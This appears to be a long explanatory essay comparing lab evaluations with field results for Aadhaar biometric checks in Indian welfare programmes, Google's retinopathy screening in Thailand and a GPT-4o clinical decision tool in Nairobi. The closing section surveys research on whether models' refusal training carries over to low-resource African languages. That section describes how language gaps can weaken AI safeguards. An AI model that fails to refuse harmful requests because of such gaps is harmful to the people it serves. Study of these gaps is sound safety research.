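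In their reply the following month, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar accepted that they should have clearly distinguished the two kinds of evidence, but they defended the finding. Shipments and leakage changed abruptly in July for rice and wheat, but not for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the government did not reconcile. The change was also larger in subdistricts where dealers had used the machines for longer, which had been chosen by lottery. Even before reconciliation began, dealers in those subdistricts expected the bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72%, presumably because they expected to steal less. The economists preferred the first month's figures because the government enforced its rules most closely then.

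These points make it hard to doubt that reconciliation caused the fall in measured leakage, but they do not show that theft would have stayed lower, because enforcement did not last long enough to tell. Muralidharan and colleagues provide the best evidence on this by estimating what would have happened if every dealer had started with no unsold grain on the books. Their estimate uses randomized differences in these balances and suggests a smaller fall in leakage, with no significant harm to households. Drèze and colleagues call it very speculative, and it is an extrapolation, since even the later subdistricts had accumulated two months of balances. Both sides agree that the reform, as the state carried it out, did serious harm.

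### What the spending records leave out

The disagreement was possible only because the economists had two sets of data, the government's records of what it sent out and a household survey of what people received. The two are connected by a simple identity:

*amount the government sent = amount households received + leakage*

With only the first term, nobody can tell which of the other two has changed.

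| | Sent by the government | Received by households | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, employment scheme | No significant change | Up 24% | Down about 41% |
| Jharkhand, fingerprint check alone | No change | No change on average | No change |
| Jharkhand, first month of reconciliation | Down 31% | Down, by about a third of the cut | Down, by about two-thirds of the cut |

An auditor with only Andhra Pradesh's accounts would have concluded that the cards achieved nothing, because spending was the same as before. An auditor with the same kind of accounts from Jharkhand would have inferred a great success, counting all of the missing 31% as prevented theft. A household survey alone would not have shown the money the government saved.

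Jharkhand made a similar mistake with its list of ration cards. In 2017 it cancelled cards that had no Aadhaar number and announced that it had removed fakes. About 6% of cards in the ten study districts disappeared between October 2016 and May 2018. According to Drèze and colleagues, the trial's own survey data indicate that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others. They report that the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, had lost its card.

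Cancellations can also make the system look better than it is. Muralidharan and colleagues regard many of Jharkhand's problems as temporary, because the share of beneficiaries with a linked card later rose from 77% to over 98%. But deleting unlinked cards raises this share without helping anyone. If the state deleted 6% of cards, all of them unlinked, a rate of 77% would become about 82%. Most of the increase must therefore have had another cause. Still, we can't tell from the percentage alone how many people gained a link and how many lost a card.

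Complaints were also an unreliable guide. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who now found it harder to steal passed on stories of broken machines and stranded pensioners, and in 2013 the government nearly abandoned the cards. In Jharkhand, officials dismissed similar stories from food-rights activists as exaggerated, but those stories were largely right. Satisfaction surveys aren't conclusive either. In a large national survey from 2019, 67% of people who had been refused a service because of Aadhaar said they were satisfied with Aadhaar.

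### Fraud, connections and political aims

In both states, the fingerprint check was meant to establish who was standing at the machine. In Andhra Pradesh, this addressed a common problem that Muralidharan and colleagues call identity fraud. Of the job cards on which the government had paid wages, about 26% belonged to households that reported receiving nothing, and the reform reduced this share by 8 percentage points. In Jharkhand, at most 3% of ration cards were fake. The more common problem there was what they call quantity fraud, in which dealers gave real customers less than they were due. A customer can scan her finger, get a match and still leave with 20 kg of rice when she should have 25 kg. A test of whether the machine recognizes the right person would give the same result in both states, and would be nearly useless for predicting how much theft the machine would stop.

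The evidence suggests that better reception would not have solved the main problem in Jharkhand, even though the smartcards worked without a network connection. Drèze and his co-authors' earlier survey found that households needed 1.5 trips a month in villages with online checks and 1.1 in villages with offline ones. But the much larger trial found no significant difference between online and offline shops, and no sign that the check did more harm where reception was worse. The state had not assigned the offline machines by lottery, so the trial does not rule out the connection as a cause of harm. However, a household with an unlinked card had trouble whether or not the network was up.

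Jharkhand introduced the machines faster than Andhra Pradesh, although one index of the quality of government ranks it 17th of 19 Indian states and Andhra Pradesh third. It had them running in more than 90% of its shops within six months, while Andhra Pradesh, which had started in other districts years before, covered only half of payments in two years. Jharkhand's problems were therefore not simply due to poor execution. The speed probably made things worse, because the requirement came into force before a large minority of people could meet it.

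Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the governments' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, and the money it saved from theft went to workers and pensioners. Jharkhand, following national policy, wanted to save money. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from people who watched both reforms closely, and two states are too few to test it. It also needs a mechanism, since a government's aim affects claimants only through the rules applied at the counter. The most important of those rules was what the dealer or paying agent could do when the check failed.

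### A fallback that fails for the same people

Fingerprint checks fail often enough that the fallback matters a great deal. In a 2018 survey in Rajasthan, another state that used Aadhaar, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries got a match at the first attempt, and about 96% did within four. The safety of the whole system depends on what happens to the other 4%:

*share excluded = share for whom the check fails × share of those people for whom the fallback also fails*

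The second term is easy to get wrong. Suppose that 40% of all beneficiaries could not use a one-time password. Multiplying 4% by 40% gives an exclusion rate of 1.6%, which is the figure anyone would get by testing the fallback on ordinary beneficiaries. But people whose fingerprints don't match are often old or have spent their lives doing manual work, and they may be less likely than others to own a phone. If 80% of them can't use a one-time password, the exclusion rate is 3.2%.

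To use a one-time password in Jharkhand, a person needed a working phone, reception, and the correct phone number on her Aadhaar record. Few beneficiaries had all three. Some records contained the wrong number or that of the head of the household, and few people knew that the option existed. Passwords also didn't help households that had never linked their cards. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a poor widow in the state of Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and could not recover its number, because most ways of recovering it required a registered phone or email address.

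Andhra Pradesh's paper list did not require a fingerprint, a phone or electricity, but paying people without fingerprints also left room for fraud. About 11% of the households on the employment scheme's records did not exist or had moved away, and the reform did not significantly reduce this. Muralidharan and colleagues at first regarded the manual payments as a loophole, but after seeing the results they suspected that these payments were why the cards had not shut people out. They recommended a similar approach for the move to Aadhaar in other programmes. Their article appeared in October 2016, when the machines were already arriving in Jharkhand's shops.

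Jharkhand's dealers had provided an informal fallback. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow living alone whose fingerprints the machine can't read. Before reconciliation, a dealer could give her rice anyway without losing anything. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a match would be deducted from his next delivery. Like the call-back nurse, such a dealer would not appear in any description of the system, and a reform aimed at theft could remove the fallback he provided without anybody noticing.

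Neither trial randomized the fallback, so its effect is inferred from two states that also differed in the benefit, the technology and the type of fraud. Later evidence from Andhra Pradesh strengthens the inference. The state adopted Aadhaar for its ration shops but let village officials approve transactions when the technology failed. In a 2018–2019 survey of Krishna district, which Muralidharan and colleagues summarize, 2% of beneficiaries said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and the researchers reported that officials resolved these cases quickly. Krishna is the richest district in the state, and the survey had no comparison group. But Krishna used the same identity system as Jharkhand for the same kind of benefit, and 70% of the people who collected rations there thought the new system was better than the old one. In Jharkhand's online villages, 64% of the households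 that Drèze and his co-authors surveyed wanted the machines removed.

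## Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Like the fingerprint machines in India, Google's system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes can't get a reading from everyone. Google and its Thai partners tested it on stored photographs and then in working clinics, where most of the problems had causes that the first test could not reveal.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels that feed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if it starts early. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of untreated eyes with severe disease of the most advanced type go blind within five years. Laser surgery and injections make this much less likely.

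*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people every year. Nurses photographed the retina at a check-up and sent the picture to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

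### How the model grades a photograph

Google developed the model on more than 130,000 retinal photographs from the United States and India. The model checks whether a photograph is clear enough to grade. If it is, the model rates the eye on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe, or proliferative, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. It also looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The screening programme decides which grades to refer to a specialist, usually moderate disease or worse.

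Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, 900 don't, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The test flags 90 of the patients with the disease and misses 10. It also flags 90 people without the disease, so half of the 180 people it flags don't have it.

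### A validation on Thai photographs

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model detected moderate or worse disease with a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6%. Few systems get such a relevant test before they enter a new country. The photographs came from Thai patients and many makes of camera, so the result is good evidence that the model remained accurate across a change of population and equipment.

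However, all 25,326 photographs in the analysis were gradable. The full set apparently contained 29,985, based on Brant and colleagues' figures for the study, so the analysis left out about 16%, though perhaps not all for poor quality. Leaving out unreadable photographs is reasonable when testing whether the model grades correctly, because nobody can say what the correct grade would be. But poor photographs were part of how screening worked in Thailand, so the test left out this local condition even though it used local data.

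*A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* (2008), an article in a Thai health journal, had already warned that up to 30% of photographs taken through undilated pupils might be unreadable. Its solution was eye drops to widen the pupil.

Stored photographs can at least show whether a model's accuracy lasts. In *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020) tested the model on photographs from two rounds of Thai screening, two years apart. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second. The drop may be due to chance, or screening may have caught the most obvious cases in the first round, leaving harder ones for the second.

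### Eight months in eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system and interviewed them about it. Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months.

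The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. A 2026 review in the trade journal Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39%, presumably because sites differed. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures were blurred or had dark areas. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, also mention technical problems with the cameras.

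Google designed the system to reject unclear photographs. A blur can hide signs of disease, so the developers set a high quality threshold to prevent unreliable results. Under the original rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated when they had to refer someone whose eyes looked healthy to them. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. If they did this most often with patients who were hard to photograph, the accuracy study running in the same clinics would have lost some of its most difficult cases.

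Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each photograph for processing. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. A test on stored photographs could not have revealed these delays because it involves no queue of patients.

The nurses also saw benefits. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede thought the tool made her "unstoppable". Others complained that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and hoped the system's grades would support their assessments.

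The researchers then changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. This required no change to the model. Beede writes that it spared patients unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, although she gives no figures. Interviews and observation can reveal what goes wrong and why, but they can't show how many patients gave up on the second appointment or lost sight as a result.

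### The prospective study

Meanwhile, the team was measuring the system's accuracy on patients as they came in, 7,651 of them at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). In detecting vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%.

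Regional retina specialists read every image as a safety check. They had almost the same specificity as the system but lower sensitivity, at 84.8%, when judged against a separate panel of specialists. The comparison is less precise than 7,651 patients might suggest, because the confidence interval for the system's sensitivity runs from 87.1% to 95.0%, about as wide as one would expect from a sample of 200 people with the disease. The study excluded people already diagnosed with vision-threatening disease and those whose eyes the nurses could not photograph at all.

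The safety check makes it harder to say what would happen in routine use. Patients in the study had both the model and a specialist checking their photographs, and the specialist could catch some cases the model missed. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes, each of its 200 retinal specialists would have to check the photographs of 13,500 patients a year. Yuan and Lee note that the national programme's graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper version that relied on them might perform differently. The study shows that the model can grade as well as specialists in ordinary clinics, but it did not test the model without a specialist's check.

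### Why both studies can be right

The system could be about 95% accurate and still cause so much trouble in the same country at the same time because accuracy measures only the grades the model gives. Patients are also affected when it fails to give a grade.

A specificity of 95.4% means that the system wrongly flags 46 of every 1,000 people who don't have vision-threatening disease. Suppose that it rejects the photographs of 200 of those people, and that the clinic refers all of them. Among the other 800, it wrongly flags 4.6%, or 37 people. That makes 237 people who have to travel to a specialist, about five times the 46 expected from the specificity alone. If a specialist first looks at the 200 rejected photographs and can clear half of them, the total falls to 137, even though the model and its specificity haven't changed.

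The rejection rate and the share of rejected photographs that a specialist can clear are rough assumptions here, but the prospective study's referral rate shows why they matter. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight, and nobody could have estimated that rate from the model's accuracy alone.

Rejected photographs can also harm people who have the disease. If the system rejects a woman's photograph and she can't afford the trip to a specialist, a sensitivity of 91% doesn't help her. She isn't counted as a false negative in the accuracy figures, because the system never classified her eyes as healthy.

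The approval rules for such systems did little to reveal this. When the field study was published, Google had a CE mark, the European approval for medical devices, which also covered Thailand. The standards for this mark focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require evidence that a system improved patients' outcomes, according to MIT Technology Review.

### Licensing, and newer results from India and Australia

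In October 2024, Google announced that it was licensing the model to three partners, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. The announcement, *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, set a target of 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Google (2025) later promised screening for 1 million underserved people in Thailand through Perceptra. Both announcements report more than 600,000 screenings worldwide so far. Brant and colleagues give the same figure for the Indian state of Tamil Nadu alone, so most of the screenings seem to have taken place there and provide little evidence about Thai clinics.

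The best evidence on the system after deployment is still a study by Brant and colleagues, most of them from Google or its partner Aravind Eye Hospital. They took a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 Indian sites between 2019 and 2023. The model underrated four cases of severe or proliferative disease, but it still graded them as moderate, so the clinics referred those patients. However, the sample included only photographs on which three ophthalmologists could agree, which probably excluded some of the hardest ones.

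The system could not grade 20.9% of the photographs in this sample, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%. The system's rejection rate was about the same as in Thailand, even though the Indian clinics took up to three pictures of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was readable. The rate was 32.5% among people over 60 and 14.9% among younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding of the eye and pupils that don't widen fully may explain the difference. Accuracy on gradable photographs therefore describes younger patients better than older ones.

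In *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a more independent test, Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Google's system with two competitors on 188 photographs of 94 people in remote Western Australia, most of them from First Nations communities. Google's system rejected only four photographs, perhaps because the clinic used an automated camera. But only 39 photographs showed disease that required referral, and the researchers ran Google's system afterwards, in batches, because it did not yet work with their viewing software. The test therefore left out slow connections and queues, as the first Thai study had.

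| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, stored photographs | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% | Left out |
| Thailand, prospective | Vision-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% | 8% to 39% |
| India, after deployment | Severe or proliferative | 97.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% |
| Remote Australia | Moderate or worse | 100% | 94.8% | 2.1% |

The tests counted different severities of disease as positive, so small differences in sensitivity between them mean little. The model's accuracy stayed high in every test, but the share of photographs rejected varied widely.

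Other systems have not always kept their accuracy. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial system on pictures that field workers in India took with handheld cameras, without dilating patients' eyes. The system had been developed on hospital photographs of dilated eyes, and its sensitivity for disease that needed referral was only 72%. An independent comparison described in Retinal Physician tested eight systems with European approval on the same London patients. Individual systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. A hospital choosing a different system therefore can't rely on the good record of Google's.

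### Whether patients got treatment

Screening saves sight only if patients get treated. Brant and colleagues estimate that clinics using the system have referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, but they did not count how many saw a specialist or received treatment. Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders*, estimated the health gains for Thailand with an economic model rather than by following patients. Yuan and Lee describe several expected benefits of the Thai deployment, including better attendance after referral, as "implied but unproven".

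A chain of multiplications shows how much this matters:

*share of sick people treated = share screened × sensitivity × share who attend × share of those treated*

If 60% of people with the disease are screened, sensitivity is 91%, and we use invented figures of 50% for follow-up attendance and 80% for treatment among those who attend, 22% of people with the disease get treated. Raising sensitivity to 97% increases this to 23%, while raising attendance to 80% increases it to 35%. There is some evidence that AI screening can increase attendance. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up.

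More screening brings more referrals. The Thai news site Sanook (2026) reported in November that the health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI retinal screening with a target of 4 million people, though not necessarily with Google's system. At the prospective study's referral rate, screening that many people would send about 1.26 million to specialists.

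## An AI aid for clinicians in Nairobi, from first study to randomized trial

Researchers in Kenya tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work, and followed patients afterwards, whereas most studies of Google's eye-screening system measured only how well it graded photographs. A first study in 2025 found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. A later randomized trial in the same clinic network found no clear benefit for patients.

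Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, developed the tool. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree, and diagnose and prescribe on their own. Each time an officer finishes a section of the electronic notes, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The model's instructions include a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The officer sees the model's answer as a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow is a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change the plan.

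Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the tool helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, as Njeri might well have done with the boy's cold. Penda therefore made the checks automatic.

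### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic, so 57 saw the tool's alerts and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

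The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29. This makes the error rates uncertain, but it should not favour either group, since the raters didn't know who had the tool. A bigger problem is that they saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who had always told patients when to come back, but now also wrote it down, would seem to have made fewer errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

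Korom and colleagues stress that the result required both a tool that fitted the clinicians' workflow and active efforts to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the answers came too slowly when many people used the system at once, so they rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds. They also found that some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was too late to change the prescription.

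From March, experienced colleagues coached the clinicians, and Penda told each of them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda did not randomize the coaching and had changed the software shortly before, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. The 13% therefore reflects the tool and Penda's efforts together, and a clinic that only installs the software should probably expect results closer to the first month's.

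### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

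Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds with the tool. The unadjusted ratio was 1.08, but the adjusted ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. In news coverage, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

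The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table combines these real patient numbers with invented failure rates.

| | Patients with tool | Patients without | Failures with tool | Failures without |
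|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 | 3% | 4% |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 | 0.75% | 1% |
| Both clinics | 1,178 | 986 | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are more common. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, so their ratio is a fairer comparison than the raw rates, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

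The notes did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost.

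The trial recorded 33 hospitalizations and deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the main comparison, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without were hospitalized or died. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds of these outcomes to almost a doubling. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion includes the more accurate warning that the trial was too small to establish this for rare harms.

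### A thousand red alerts

AI Consult has two safeguards, because the model checks the clinician's work and the clinician then decides whether to trust its advice. The trial's panel of physicians examined both by reviewing 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the model's advice safe or mostly safe in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered their decision about how far to follow it unjustified in 716 cases.

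Most of the unjustified decisions must have involved clinicians holding back from the advice, which means the human check mostly blocked good advice. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 decisions to follow it partly or not at all were also unjustified.

Human review, which developers often present as protection against a model's mistakes, works only if people reject bad advice more often than good. A clinician who ignores 80% of alerts without reading them stops 80% of the dangerous advice, but also 80% of the useful advice. An evaluator who counted only the dangerous advice she stopped would rate her an excellent safeguard.

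A review of the earlier, button-operated version suggests that clinicians were not very selective about which advice they followed. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 58% of that advice ended up in the final notes, fully or in part. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This contrast may exaggerate how easily they were misled. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated most serious, they found that in many of them the model had failed to correct an error or had endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could follow such advice without changing their notes, but following good advice usually required a change.

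Some of the model's mistakes occurred because it failed to account for the local setting. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A Kenyan clinician would spot these errors more easily than a plausible but wrong drug.

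Clinicians sometimes had good reasons to ignore an alert. One told Korom and colleagues that the tool gave a red alert for injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting everything. The trial's panel may also have missed reasons that clinicians never wrote down. An alert can also fail because nobody sees it. Early in the 2025 study, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the baby's breathing. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In a test of the model's advice alone, this case would have counted as a success.

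### Why patients did not measurably benefit

The tool may have helped patients too little for the trial to detect. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that clear up anyway, so a better decision often makes no difference to how they feel two weeks later. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. For smaller effects, the standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

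*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The totals below cover both groups and include the trial's allowance of 50% more patients, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results.

| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Reduction | Patients needed |
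|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 7,000 |
| 1.54% | 23% | 39,000 |
| 1.74% | 13% | 128,000 |
| 1.87% | 6.5% | 529,000 |

If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, 13% fewer errors might mean 13% fewer failures. If only half did, the reduction would be 6.5%, and a trial to detect it would need more patients than Penda sees in a year. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

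The conditions of the trial may also have reduced the effect. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, and the first study may have depended partly on such incentives. Some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from the button version, which had been available at all 16 clinics in 2024.

A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Rated errors are a proxy, and prescribing did not change in the trial, which gives some reason to doubt that they track what happens to patients. Patients' own reports are also limited evidence. In the first study, 3.8% of patients with the tool and 4.3% without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be chance. Penda also reached only about 39% of patients. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate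 ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Some had presumably wanted an antibiotic and were happy to get one, so a clinic that judged its care by whether patients went elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

### A similar test in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared judgements based on notes with judgements by physicians who had seen the patients. In the study, 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, examined 660 patients in 2025. They wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

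The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer medicines but included more useless tests. For example, the model's feedback led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive.

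Academic physicians who read the records of 59 of these patients judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a reduction of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to concern high blood pressure, which the academics thought more worth treating. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the examining physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up the treatment. The study can't show which explanation is right, and because physicians treated all the patients, it did not measure the effect on anyone's health. But it does show that the result can depend on who rates the plans and what they know about the patient.

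The health workers were also poor at filtering the advice. Abaluck and colleagues' counts imply that the workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another language model sorted the recommendations, but a three-point difference suggests that the human check added very little.

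Results on written test questions can look much better. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), language models outperformed clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, where the models' answers were slightly worse. Such a test gives little evidence of whether a busy health worker will use the right answers and ignore the wrong ones.

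### What a public clinic may lack

Penda was an unusually good place to introduce AI Consult. It has had electronic records since 2017, and its clinicians type their notes during the visit, which AI Consult requires. A clinic with paper records could not use the tool. Penda also has laboratories and pharmacies on site, so a clinician who gets an alert about a missing test can often order it immediately. Supervisors audit the notes and give regular feedback. An earlier system of simple reminders, together with other improvements, had already raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

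Obong'o and colleagues say Penda's clinics are not representative of most in Kenya, because their infrastructure is much stronger. Even so, clinicians told the researchers that the tool was hard to use when the network failed or the system froze, much as slow connections had delayed screening in Thailand.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources, where care has more room to improve. That is possible, but in Kano most plans contained errors and the feedback hardly reduced them. A public clinic may also have less time for each patient. In the first Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though in the trial it took 11 minutes in both groups. If the tool did add three minutes per patient, a clinician who sees 40 patients a day would need two more hours or have to start ignoring the alerts.

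## Whether models refuse harmful requests in African languages as they do in English

In Nairobi, a clinician could catch some of the model's bad advice. People who use a chatbot at home have no such reviewer, and their main protection is often the model's refusal of harmful requests. A bank or clinic that adopts a model gets this protection without extra work, because the model has already been trained to refuse. Whether the model still refuses harmful requests there depends partly on the language people write in.

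### How models learn to refuse

A newly trained language model will continue almost any text, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers therefore train it further on sample requests with good answers, some of which are refusals. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and more training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and found that developers designed most of these methods for English. The methods need large collections of examples and human ratings, which hardly exist for most African languages.

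Some safety training in English probably carries over to African languages. A model that has read many languages represents theft in partly similar ways in English and Swahili, so learning to refuse a request in one may help it refuse the same request in the other. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, cite experiments in which safety training in English made models safer in other languages too, though mostly in languages with plenty of digital text. In a language it has rarely seen, a model may not recognize what the person wants, or it may understand the request well enough to help but fail to connect it with what it learned to refuse.

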